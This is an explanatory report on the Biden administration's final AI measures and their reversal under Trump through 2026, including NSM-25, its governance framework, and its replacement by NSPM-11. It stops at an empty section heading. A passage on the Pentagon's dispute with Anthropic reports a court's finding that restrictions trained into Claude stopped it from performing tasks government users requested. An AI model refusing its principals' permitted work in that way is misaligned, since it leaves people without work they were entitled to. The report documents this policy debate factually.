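# The Biden administration's last AI measures and what became of them, 2024–2026

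## What an outgoing president can leave behind, and how it is undone

Between September 2024 and 20 January 2025, US President Joe Biden's administration took a series of measures on artificial intelligence (AI). They included a national security memorandum, a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips, tighter controls aimed at China, executive orders on data centers and cybersecurity, and an international network of government institutes that test AI models. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, had required or prompted many of these measures. Donald Trump, who had campaigned on repealing that order, won the election of 5 November 2024 and took office on 20 January 2025.

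Americans call rules issued in an administration's last months "midnight" regulations, and often suspect the outgoing administration of trying to constrain the next one. Making a policy costly, slow or legally hard for a successor to undo is called entrenchment. A late date does not establish entrenchment, since an agency may finish in January because the work took that long. How easily a new president can drop the result depends largely on its legal form, whatever its makers hoped.

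### The calendar

Biden wrote Executive Order 14110 largely as a list of tasks with deadlines. The order, as published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days, until 28 March 2024, to issue guidance on how agencies use AI, and another 180 days, until late September, to settle how they buy it. White House staff had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to give the president a draft national security memorandum. Biden was running for a second term when he set these deadlines.

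| Date | Measure | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
| January 2024 | Reports by US cloud providers on foreign customers who train large models | Proposed rule |
| March 2024 | M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | Budget-office guidance |
| August 2024 | Testing agreements of the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreement |
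| September 2024 | Reports by developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters | Proposed rule |
| September 2024 | M-24-18, on agencies' purchases of AI | Budget-office guidance |
| 24 October 2024 | NSM-25, the memorandum on AI and national security | National security memorandum |
| 28 October 2024 | Treasury limits on US investment in Chinese technology, AI included | Final rule |
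| 5 November 2024 | Presidential election | |
| November 2024 | Statement with China on human control over nuclear weapons | International arrangement |
| November 2024 | First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) | International arrangement |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips | Interim final rule |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, on worldwide exports of AI chips and some model weights | Interim final rule |
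| 14 January 2025 | Executive Order 14141, on AI data centers | Executive order |
| 15 January 2025 | Controls on foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs | Interim final rule |
| 16 January 2025 | Executive Order 14144, on cybersecurity | Executive order |
| 20 January 2025 | Inauguration of Donald Trump | |

The January dates come from the day-by-day list in the Center for AI Policy's *Biden's Final AI Flurry Raises Important Questions for President Trump to Answer* (2025). Elsewhere, the foundry rule is dated 16 January, when it was officially published. The guidance, the proposed rules and the security memorandum came before the election, and all the chip rules in the table came after it.

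### Legal forms and what it takes to reverse them

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. The next president can revoke it with a signature, without notice, a hearing or a vote. Such orders usually end with a clause saying that they create no rights enforceable in court, so few people outside government have legal grounds to defend one.

Revoking an order does not undo what agencies have already done, though. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, a guide from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sorts the products of Executive Order 14110 into standalone projects, guidelines, programs and regulations. The projects were finished and public. One was a guide to the risks of generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, which needed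 no further approval to exist. The group judged the other categories more exposed, since staff have to keep applying a guideline or running a program.

A national security memorandum works the same way for defense, intelligence and foreign policy. A later president can rescind it acting alone, but this can take time. Trump ordered a review of all Biden's security memoranda on his first day but did not replace NSM-25 until 5 June 2026.

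The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues its guidance, and a later director can replace it with another memorandum. Sometimes the guidance is also based on a statute. In Executive Order 14110, Biden tied the guidance on purchasing AI partly to the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, so a successor could rewrite the guidance but could not simply abandon the subject.

The Biden administration proposed reporting requirements for cloud providers in January 2024 and for AI model developers that September, but finalized neither. Proposed rules are not binding, so a new administration can stop them by not finalizing them.

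Final rules have the force of law. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how agencies make rules, covers repealing and amending rules as well as issuing them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. To repeal a rule, an agency must therefore publish a proposal, take comments and give its reasons, unless an exception applies. *Presidential Transitions*, also from the service, notes that even changing a rule's effective date generally counts as an amendment. Under a 2022 appeals court ruling that the service describes, a rule is final once the government has put it on public inspection, even before it is published.

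An agency can issue an interim final rule, which becomes binding before the agency answers public comments. Agencies sometimes do this when they claim "good cause" for skipping the advance comment stage. An interim final rule suits an administration that is short of time, but the next administration can use the pending comments to write a different final rule.

Export controls depart further from the ordinary pattern because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempted the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes these controls, from most of the APA, including its notice-and-comment requirements and its provisions for judicial review. BIS could therefore issue a far-reaching chip rule a week before an inauguration. But the exemption also made such a rule a poor way to bind a successor, since the next leadership of BIS could withdraw it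 without notice and comment, and a company or group that liked the rule would have had little basis to sue.

Officials may also leave a rule on the books and decline to enforce it. Since the Supreme Court decided *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Non-enforcement is fast, but companies are still legally bound by the rule, and a later official could start enforcing it again. Congress can get a similar result by attaching riders to agency spending bills that forbid the use of money to implement or enforce particular rules, a method described in the Congressional Research Service's *Midnight Rulemaking* (2016).

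Congress has a stronger tool in the Congressional Review Act of 1996. As the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) explains, Congress can nullify a rule at once with a resolution passed by a simple majority in each house and signed by the president. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) adds that the result is unusually hard to reverse because the law bars courts from reviewing it and bars the agency from issuing another rule "in substantially the same form".

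A "lookback" clause lets a new Congress disapprove rules submitted near the end of the previous one. The House calculated that the clause covered rules submitted from 16 August 2024 to 3 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. That period included the December chip controls. Rules from mid-January went directly to the new Congress, which could disapprove them under the ordinary procedure. Congress has recently also disapproved older agency decisions by treating them as rules, though agencies had never submitted them. The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (2026) lists the disapproval of an Alaska land plan from April 2022, which became possible after congressional auditors classified the plan as a rule.

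Congress did not use the Act against the AI Diffusion Rule. Instead, BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The ban on similar rules may be part of the reason Congress left the matter to BIS, though that is a guess. An administration that wants to design its own chip controls has little to gain from a resolution that could stop BIS from writing them.

These procedures don't apply to voluntary agreements with companies, which create no legal duty to repeal. US AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government access to new models before and after release, and they last as long as both sides find them useful. International arrangements such as the Network or the nuclear statement with China are political commitments. A new administration can stop attending a group like the Network, or stay and change what it does, and the other governments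 can carry on without it.

Only a statute keeps one president acting alone from reversing a policy, and Biden's late AI measures did not include one. More than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged the Congress of 2023–24 to establish US AISI in law. Members of both parties sponsored bills to do so, but Congress did not pass them.

### Telling design from late timing

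Research on midnight regulation has found little evidence that late rules are usually meant to trap the next administration. The fullest study is a 2012 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. It found that "the overwhelming majority" of rulemaking in a president's last months looks like "simple hurrying to finish tasks" that a transition would otherwise delay or derail (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2021). Many of the rules were routine, and agencies had begun most of them before the transition or were meeting deadlines outside their control. This finding is the starting presumption for judging a late rule, though it concerns rules in general and a worldwide chip licensing system is hardly routine.

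It is harder to say how many such rules survive, because the Congressional Review Act provides a firm count only of those Congress overturns. Congress used the Act once before 2017, 16 times in 2017 and three times in 2021. In 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026), Trump signed a record 22 disapprovals, 13 of them against rules from the lookback window. GAO, the congressional audit office, counts 462 major rules over Biden's term, so even if all 22 disapprovals had struck major rules, they would amount to less than 5 percent. Total losses are higher, since agencies later repealed some rules and courts struck down others, but Congress evidently does not overturn most late rules in the next president's first year.

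Four questions help to separate entrenchment from ordinary lateness, and they apply to each of the Biden measures:

- When did the work begin? A task that dates from October 2023 cannot have been a response to the election of November 2024.
- What did officials say they intended? Statements to the public need some discounting, since few officials would announce a plan to bind their successor.
- What device, if any, made the measure hard to undo? It might be a basis in statute, a signed contract, money already spent, or a commitment that foreign partners would hold the next government to.
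- Had the measure taken effect before 20 January 2025? If it had not, the new administration could often stop it by delay alone.

Under the Congressional Review Act, a major rule must normally wait 60 days before it takes effect. For a major rule to take effect by the inauguration, an agency therefore had to publish it by 21 November 2024, unless it could claim an exception such as good cause. GAO found that 119 of the 462 major rules had effective dates inconsistent with this wait. A rule can also take effect months before its compliance date, the day from which companies must meet its duties. The AI Diffusion Rule was one such rule, and its main duties would have begun under Trump.

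The lookback window also provides weak evidence that the administration did not plan to entrench its AI rules. The risk was publicly known by June 2024, when Roll Call's *Biden rules issued from now on vulnerable to repeal if he loses* (2024) estimated that the safe period had already ended. An administration that wanted to protect its rules from a hostile Congress had good reason to finish them that spring, but BIS issued the main chip rules in December and January, when they were most exposed to repeal. This evidence is weak because the rules may not have been ready earlier.

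### What Biden officials said they wanted

In December 2024, White House communications director Ben LaBolt sent allies a memo on the president's remaining weeks. *Biden plans measures on AI, clemency and lands in final stretch* (Wingrove and Martin, 2024) reported that the memo listed AI among the areas for upcoming announcements, along with student debt, clemency, land protection and new funding awards. LaBolt did not specify the AI measures. He wrote that a presidency's impact is "evaluated for years and decades to come" and compared Biden's policies to seeds that had begun to sprout.

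Wingrove and Martin described the effort as an attempt to "codify" and "enshrine" a legacy, but those words are theirs rather than LaBolt's. The memo is good evidence that the White House planned AI announcements for the end of the term and cared how long its work would last, as any outgoing administration does. Nothing they report from the memo concerns making a measure hard to repeal.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, spoke on 9 December 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he said the administration had 42 days left and he intended to use all of them. He confirmed that work on energy for AI was under way and traced it to a meeting in September, before the election, between White House officials and AI, chip, data center and utility companies.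 He also hinted at further action on which countries could buy American chips, and on smuggling.

Buchanan expected "far more continuity than not continuity" from the Trump team. He listed the main aims as building AI infrastructure in the United States, making the systems safe, using AI in national security work and keeping China from catching up, and he did not consider these partisan. He foresaw some disagreement, chiefly over AI in domestic agencies, and said the new team would make its own decisions there. He stressed that US AISI was entirely voluntary and saw no reason why it should not have bipartisan support. He said he hoped the Network would continue. When his host, Gregory Allen, asked about a stronger multilateral system of export controls on the Cold War model, Buchanan answered that nobody would design a new regime in 42 days.

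Buchanan was speaking on stage to a sympathetic interviewer during the transition and had good reason to sound accommodating, so his silence about binding Trump proves little. What he did say is more useful, because it shows that he was counting on the next administration to agree with him. An official who expects agreement has less need to make measures legally hard to reverse.

### The first reversals

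Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office. Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025) revoked it alongside a long list of Biden orders on equity, climate, immigration and public health. Trump later put the total revoked at 78 orders and memoranda in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

Trump's list includes an order of 16 January 2025 on federal jobs for former AmeriCorps volunteers, but omits the data center order of 14 January, the cybersecurity order of 16 January and NSM-25. Since the drafters caught other orders from the same week, lack of time cannot fully explain why these stayed in force. The Center for AI Policy, writing on 24 January, pointed to aims that Trump and Biden shared, such as energy production and competition with China, and to the complexity of the chip rules. The White House gave no reason.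 FedScoop's *Trump orders review of Biden admin's AI work* reports that it did not answer a reporter's question about NSM-25 and the data center order.

In Executive Order 14148, Trump gave his economic and domestic policy advisers 45 days to propose further orders to rescind. He gave his national security adviser the same 45 days to review every national security memorandum issued under Biden and recommend which to rescind.

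On the same day, Trump froze rulemaking. Under the memorandum in the Federal Register's *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025), agencies could not propose or issue any rule until a Trump appointee had approved it, and had to withdraw rules they had sent for publication that had not yet appeared. For published rules not yet in effect, Trump asked agencies only to "consider" a delay of 60 days, to 21 March. Eight years earlier, his chief of staff had told agencies to "temporarily postpone" such rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* records.

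The softer wording suits the law, because delaying a rule can itself require rulemaking. Matthew Vaeth, then acting director of OMB, reminded agencies of this in *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze* (2025) and advised them to give a separate explanation for each rule they postponed. He also told them to withdraw everything then awaiting OMB's regulatory review, and complained that the outgoing administration had "hastily published" on 19 January an edition of the Federal Register dated 21 January. His account of the final weekend is hostile to that administration and mentions no AI rule.

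The freeze mainly affected unfinished AI measures. It stalled the two proposed reporting rules, which had no legal force. It did not suspend rules already in effect, even those with distant compliance dates, and it allowed exceptions for national security, the basis for export controls.

Three days after the inauguration, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), to address agency actions that remained in place after Executive Order 14110 was revoked. He told his advisers on science and technology, AI and cryptocurrency, and national security to review all actions taken under the earlier order and identify any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law",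 and grant all available exemptions in the meantime. The OMB director had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18, and the advisers had 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to write an action plan.

The review covered NSM-25 because Biden had stated in the memorandum's first section that it fulfilled a directive of Executive Order 14110 of 2023 (White House, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). It largely did not cover the chip rules and the data center order, which had separate legal foundations. Commentators disagreed about whether Executive Order 14110 had created US AISI. Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* said it had, in which case revoking the order would have left the institute without a legal basis. Americans for Responsible Innovation traced the institute instead to longstanding powers of the Commerce Department. The order's section on safety standards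 supports the second account, because Biden assigned tasks to NIST there and did not mention an institute.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 remains revoked, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds some similar tasks in Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Biden's order required companies to report on their most powerful models by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Trump's order instead asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners, and companies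 may refuse.

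## The October 2024 national security memorandum

In NSM-25, Biden told defense and intelligence agencies how to adopt AI and limit its risks. He signed it on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election, but had ordered the work almost a year earlier, in Executive Order 14110. The law firm Covington, in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), described NSM-25 as the latest in a series of steps to carry out that order.

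Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the memorandum the country's "first-ever strategy" for using AI in national security and managing the risks (Stars and Stripes, 2024). In *The National Security Memo on AI*, Shaw (2025) counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies and found the memorandum more than twice as long as any other Biden security memorandum except one on critical infrastructure.

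NSM-25 stayed in force for about 19 months, less than three of them under Biden. Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026.

### What NSM-25 ordered

By 2024 private companies were building the most capable AI systems, mostly without the government's involvement. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden warned that the country could lose ground to its rivals unless its security agencies learned to use these systems quickly and responsibly.

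Biden told the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which acts for the 18 US intelligence agencies, to form a working group on buying AI. The group would recommend changes to federal purchasing rules so that agencies could buy faster and companies without experienced contracting teams could compete. Agencies also had to speed up the security approvals AI systems need before running on their networks, and plan for large AI models when they built or renovated computing centers. The Defense Department would study which allies it could develop AI with.

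Biden expected foreign states to try to obtain American AI technology through spying, investment and research partnerships. He asked for a review of intelligence priorities to give more weight to such threats, and told ODNI to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and how foreign actors might disrupt them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, had to consider whether a deal would expose proprietary AI techniques or "critical technical artifacts", the memorandum's term for information that would make a model much cheaper to copy or use. The main example was model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what an AI model outputs. NSM-25 did not restrict chip exports, which BIS handled in separate rules.

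Biden declared it a national security priority to let highly skilled noncitizens in AI and related fields enter and work in the United States. The State, Defense and Homeland Security departments had to use "all available legal authorities" to attract them, and White House staff had to convene agencies to look for ways to process their visas faster. The departments could use only their existing powers, because a memorandum cannot create a new visa or raise a limit set by Congress.

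Biden made US AISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary safety testing. If developers agreed, the institute would test at least two frontier models (general-purpose systems close to the best available) before their public release. It would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The institute would give the results to the developer and the national security adviser, write guidance for developers, and report to the president at least once a year.

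Biden assigned the classified tests to agencies that held the relevant secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA) would test for cyber threats, and the Energy Department for nuclear and radiological ones. The Energy Department had to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving the model. An agency that wanted to use a model for its own security work had to judge whether it was suitable under a companion document, and US AISI had no role in that decision.

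### The companion framework

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) applied to AI inside national security systems, a legal category that covers government computer systems used for intelligence and military purposes. Other federal uses of AI came under M-24-10, the budget office's guidance. The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to:

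- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, sex, religion, disability or similar characteristics;
- infer a person's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason, such as protecting the health of consenting staff;
- infer religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
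- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before an attack, without rigorous testing of the system and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers of this;
- remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

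These bans differed in how much they added to existing law. Agencies already had to avoid unlawful discrimination and unlawful suppression of speech. The ban on inferring people's religion or politics from biometric data applied whether or not the practice was already illegal. The rule on casualty estimates allowed agencies to go ahead if they met its condition.

A use was "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, safety or democratic values. The White House presumed that seven kinds of activity were high-impact, including tracking people in real time by biometrics for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or insider threat, and handling sensitive chemical, biological or nuclear materials that could accidentally be turned into weapons. Some subjects fell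 under both the prohibitions and the high-impact rules. For example, an agency could not let AI make the final decision in an immigration case, but it could let AI influence the decision if it followed the high-impact rules.

Before using a new or existing high-impact AI system, an agency had to assess the system's purpose, benefits, risks and data. It then had to test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Agencies also had to check the system for harmful bias, train its operators, guard against overreliance on it, name the people accountable for decisions, and monitor the system after deployment.

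The framework gave agencies additional duties when they used AI that affected government staff, such as tools for hiring, promotion or medical diagnosis. They had to consult the workforce, tell employees when AI had informed a decision against them, and offer human review where practicable.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive particular high-impact safeguards for up to a year at a time, but could not waive any of the nine prohibitions. The framework text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) required the officer to find in writing that a safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The department head and the national security adviser had to be notified of each waiver within three days, and departments had to publish the number of waivers every year.

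The White House left autonomous weapons out of the high-impact category and referred agencies to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomy in weapons.

### Plans for the long term

Several of the memorandum's provisions show that Biden wanted this work to continue after he left. He told the Commerce Department to build an "enduring capability" to test frontier models. Seven departments and agencies had to report to the president on their progress every year for at least five years after their first report, which would have taken the reporting into the 2030s. The memorandum also refers repeatedly to "successor" policies and processes.

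But none of this made the memorandum hard to cancel, since Biden based it on presidential authority alone. Only the planned change to federal purchasing rules might have been harder to undo, since a later administration would have had to amend those rules again. The working group's recommendations were not due until May 2025, though, so a new administration could stop the plan before it produced a regulation. The framework was also easy to change. A committee of deputy heads of departments could update it, and the White House planned regular revisions, according to MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI*.

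Republicans shared many of NSM-25's aims, which was probably its best protection. In his first term Trump issued orders in 2019 and 2020 that promoted trustworthy AI in government, as Shaw points out, and signed a law that strengthened the screening of foreign investment. This fits the prediction of mostly continuity that Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, made in December 2024. The provisions on discrimination had much less Republican support.

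NSM-25 was therefore an attempt at lasting policy, but there is little sign of entrenchment.

### What happened while it stood

Most of the deadlines in NSM-25 and its framework fell after the inauguration.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 November 2024 | Working group on buying AI |
| 8 December 2024 | Coordination group of chief AI officers |
| 23 December 2024 | A chief AI officer in every covered agency |
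| 22 January 2025 | Review of intelligence priorities; first meeting on faster visas |
| 21 February 2025 | NSA and Energy Department capabilities for classified model testing |
| 22 April 2025 | US AISI's tests of two models and its guidance for developers; safeguards for high-impact AI |
| 22 May 2025 | Recommendations on purchasing rules |
| 21 July 2025 | First annual reports to the president |
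| 17 April 2026 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

Only the first three tasks, all organizational, were due under Biden. Shaw expected the White House to also finish the review of intelligence priorities before the inauguration. The framework's main safeguards did not bind agencies until Trump had been in office for three months.

Trump's reviews of Biden's security memoranda and of actions taken under Executive Order 14110 did not suspend NSM-25, so its deadlines formally remained in place through 2025. However, Trump had told agency heads to grant available exemptions from policies that conflicted with his own. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much agencies did, because under NSM-25 they sent their progress reports and lists of high-impact systems to the White House, not to the public, and some assignments were in a classified annex.

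There is better evidence that the military adopted frontier AI. By early 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, in its information systems. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a recent push to use AI in large operations, including those in Venezuela and Iran. Biden and Trump both wanted faster adoption, so the Pentagon might well have bought these systems without NSM-25.

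Pentagon policy was also changing before Trump formally replaced the memorandum. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts the department's decision to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to accept the "any lawful use" terms without assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. The company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that Anthropic allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to the Associated Press' *Trump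 calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

These demands went beyond what Biden had required of the government. The framework banned tracking people solely for exercising their rights and required safeguards for real-time biometric tracking, but it had no general ban on mass surveillance and no ban on autonomous weapons. Biden also had not settled whether a vendor could limit how the military used its product.

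After months of talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented and reports that Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business.

Courts disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing business with the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

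The appeals court's majority relied on Claude's behavior as well as the contract. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into the model had stopped it from performing tasks government users requested, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He reasoned that because Anthropic could enforce its terms through training, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". He rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

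Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. She warned that the majority's reading would force contractors to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled national security threats. After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering its options, including an appeal to the full court.

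### NSPM-11 compared with NSM-25

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026, after Hegseth's designations and before the two rulings. In it, he complained that earlier administrations had slowed military AI with "undue bureaucracy" and made agencies dependent on single vendors. He rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which included the framework. The memorandum uses "Secretary of War" for the defense secretary because the Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

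NSPM-11 still requires agencies to test AI systems, but now focuses on whether the systems work for the military. Agencies must test them for security, reliability and compatibility with one another. The defense secretary, acting through the head of the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard testing methods. Trump also asked for plans for a national security AI test range. He gave no role to the Commerce Department office that Biden had put at the center of voluntary testing for public safety. However, three days before issuing the memorandum, he had asked developers to share new models with the government under Executive Order 14409, so NSPM-11 alone does not show that he had abandoned that kind of testing.

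Biden and Trump both dealt with autonomous weapons through Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Biden's framework left this policy unchanged, while Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year. His instructions stress respect for the chain of command and do not mention human judgment, but they don't require the Pentagon to drop the phrase. The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by the deadline.

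The order worried some members of Congress. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports one challenge, and NOTUS found congressional Democrats concerned that the administration wanted to weaken safety procedures and human involvement. There is also a case for revising the directive without weakening it. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

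On surveillance, Trump replaced the framework's list with a general rule. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, to "embed ideological bias" or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and every use must respect the Constitution and privacy law. This mostly restates existing limits on agencies. The public text has no counterpart to the bans on inferring emotions and on deducing religion or politics from biometrics, or to the rule on human involvement in nuclear decisions.

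Trump also changed who is accountable for mistakes. Biden had set up oversight inside each agency, with a chief AI officer, a governance board, privacy and civil liberties officials, protection for whistleblowers and a yearly list of high-impact systems. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties at every level of command. This makes it clear who is in charge, but a commander who wants to use a system may be a poor judge of its risks, and the text does not require an independent reviewer. Trump left the details to a new governance policy, which OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, also had to issue by 3 September.

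NSM-25 had no equivalent of the ban on vendors disabling military AI. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which missions depend, or disable, degrade or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump did not name Anthropic, but the wording closely matches the Pentagon's complaint against the company. The ban plainly covers a remote shutdown. It is less clear whether it also covers a model that has learned in training to refuse certain requests, which was the question in the Anthropic case.

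Trump's NSPM-11 also adds a requirement that agency heads end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies, even when those companies work only as subcontractors. Agency heads may end a contract for default, if the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The second option lets an agency drop a vendor in a dispute like Anthropic's without designating it a security risk. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year to keep a supplier they would otherwise have to drop, and must report each waiver to the White House within 30 days. Biden's waivers had the same one-year limit but excused agencies from safeguards.

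Biden had also asked security agencies to warn one another when a contractor's AI posed risks to safety, security or human rights. In NSPM-11, contractors are a risk mainly because they might withhold their products.

### Shaw's forecast and the outcome

Writing for the think tank Institute for Law & AI in January 2025, Zach Shaw predicted topic by topic what Trump would do with NSM-25. NSPM-11 is a partial test of those predictions, since Trump also made AI policy in other documents.

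| Topic | Shaw's forecast | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Likely repeal | Gone; a ban on "ideological bias" instead |
| Safety and testing | Might survive because companies faced no new duties | Testing kept for military use; no role for Commerce |
| Foreign threats | Likely to continue, perhaps with more explicit focus on China | Continued, without naming China |
| Infrastructure | Likely to continue or expand | Plan for secure computing centers; nothing on energy or permits |
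| Hiring and training | Likely to continue | Continued, with a new reserve of outside experts |
| Skilled immigration | Uncertain | Not mentioned |

Shaw forecast well on subjects where the parties' positions were already known, correctly predicting that the discrimination provisions would go and that protection against foreign rivals would stay. Trump kept that protection in a somewhat different form, telling agencies to help AI companies guard against theft, including "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs.

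Shaw also thought Trump could cancel the memorandum on his first day, amend parts of it, or quietly tell agencies to stop carrying it out. He added that the new administration might find it more convenient to repeal the whole document and replace provisions as needed. Trump eventually did that, but only after the memorandum had been in force for more than 16 months of his term.

Shaw did not forecast the dispute over vendors. In early 2025 he asked whether Trump would see safety rules as a help or a hindrance to adopting AI. He treated those rules as government-imposed, but the restrictions that most angered the Pentagon a year later came from a company.

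### Two readings of the replacement

NSPM-11 can be read as a continuation of Biden's policy, since the two texts have much in common. Biden and Trump both told security agencies to adopt commercial AI faster, buy from several suppliers, share computing power, recruit specialists and protect American developers from foreign theft. Both also required testing and human accountability, and both relied on the same weapons directive. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed Trump's memorandum on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing its updated military policies and its plans for technical staff. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts found both strengths and gaps in the memorandum and suggested next steps for Congress.

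The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sees Trump's memorandum as a removal of safeguards. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses Trump of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law while speeding up deployment. The main support for this view is the loss of the framework. EPIC noted in 2024 that the framework, not the memorandum, contained the details of how the government would protect rights, so comparing only the two memoranda makes the change look smaller than it was.

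Judging by the published texts, the general direction of policy changed little, but EPIC is right that Trump removed safeguards, including a specific list of prohibited uses and checks that agencies had to complete before using risky systems. The practical effect is harder to judge because it depends on how closely agencies had followed the framework. The new governance policy could restore some of the lost protection. Trump asked its drafters to stay as close as appropriate to M-25-21, OMB's guidance for other federal systems. He also ordered a classified annex, so some limits on military and intelligence AI may not be public.

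## How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

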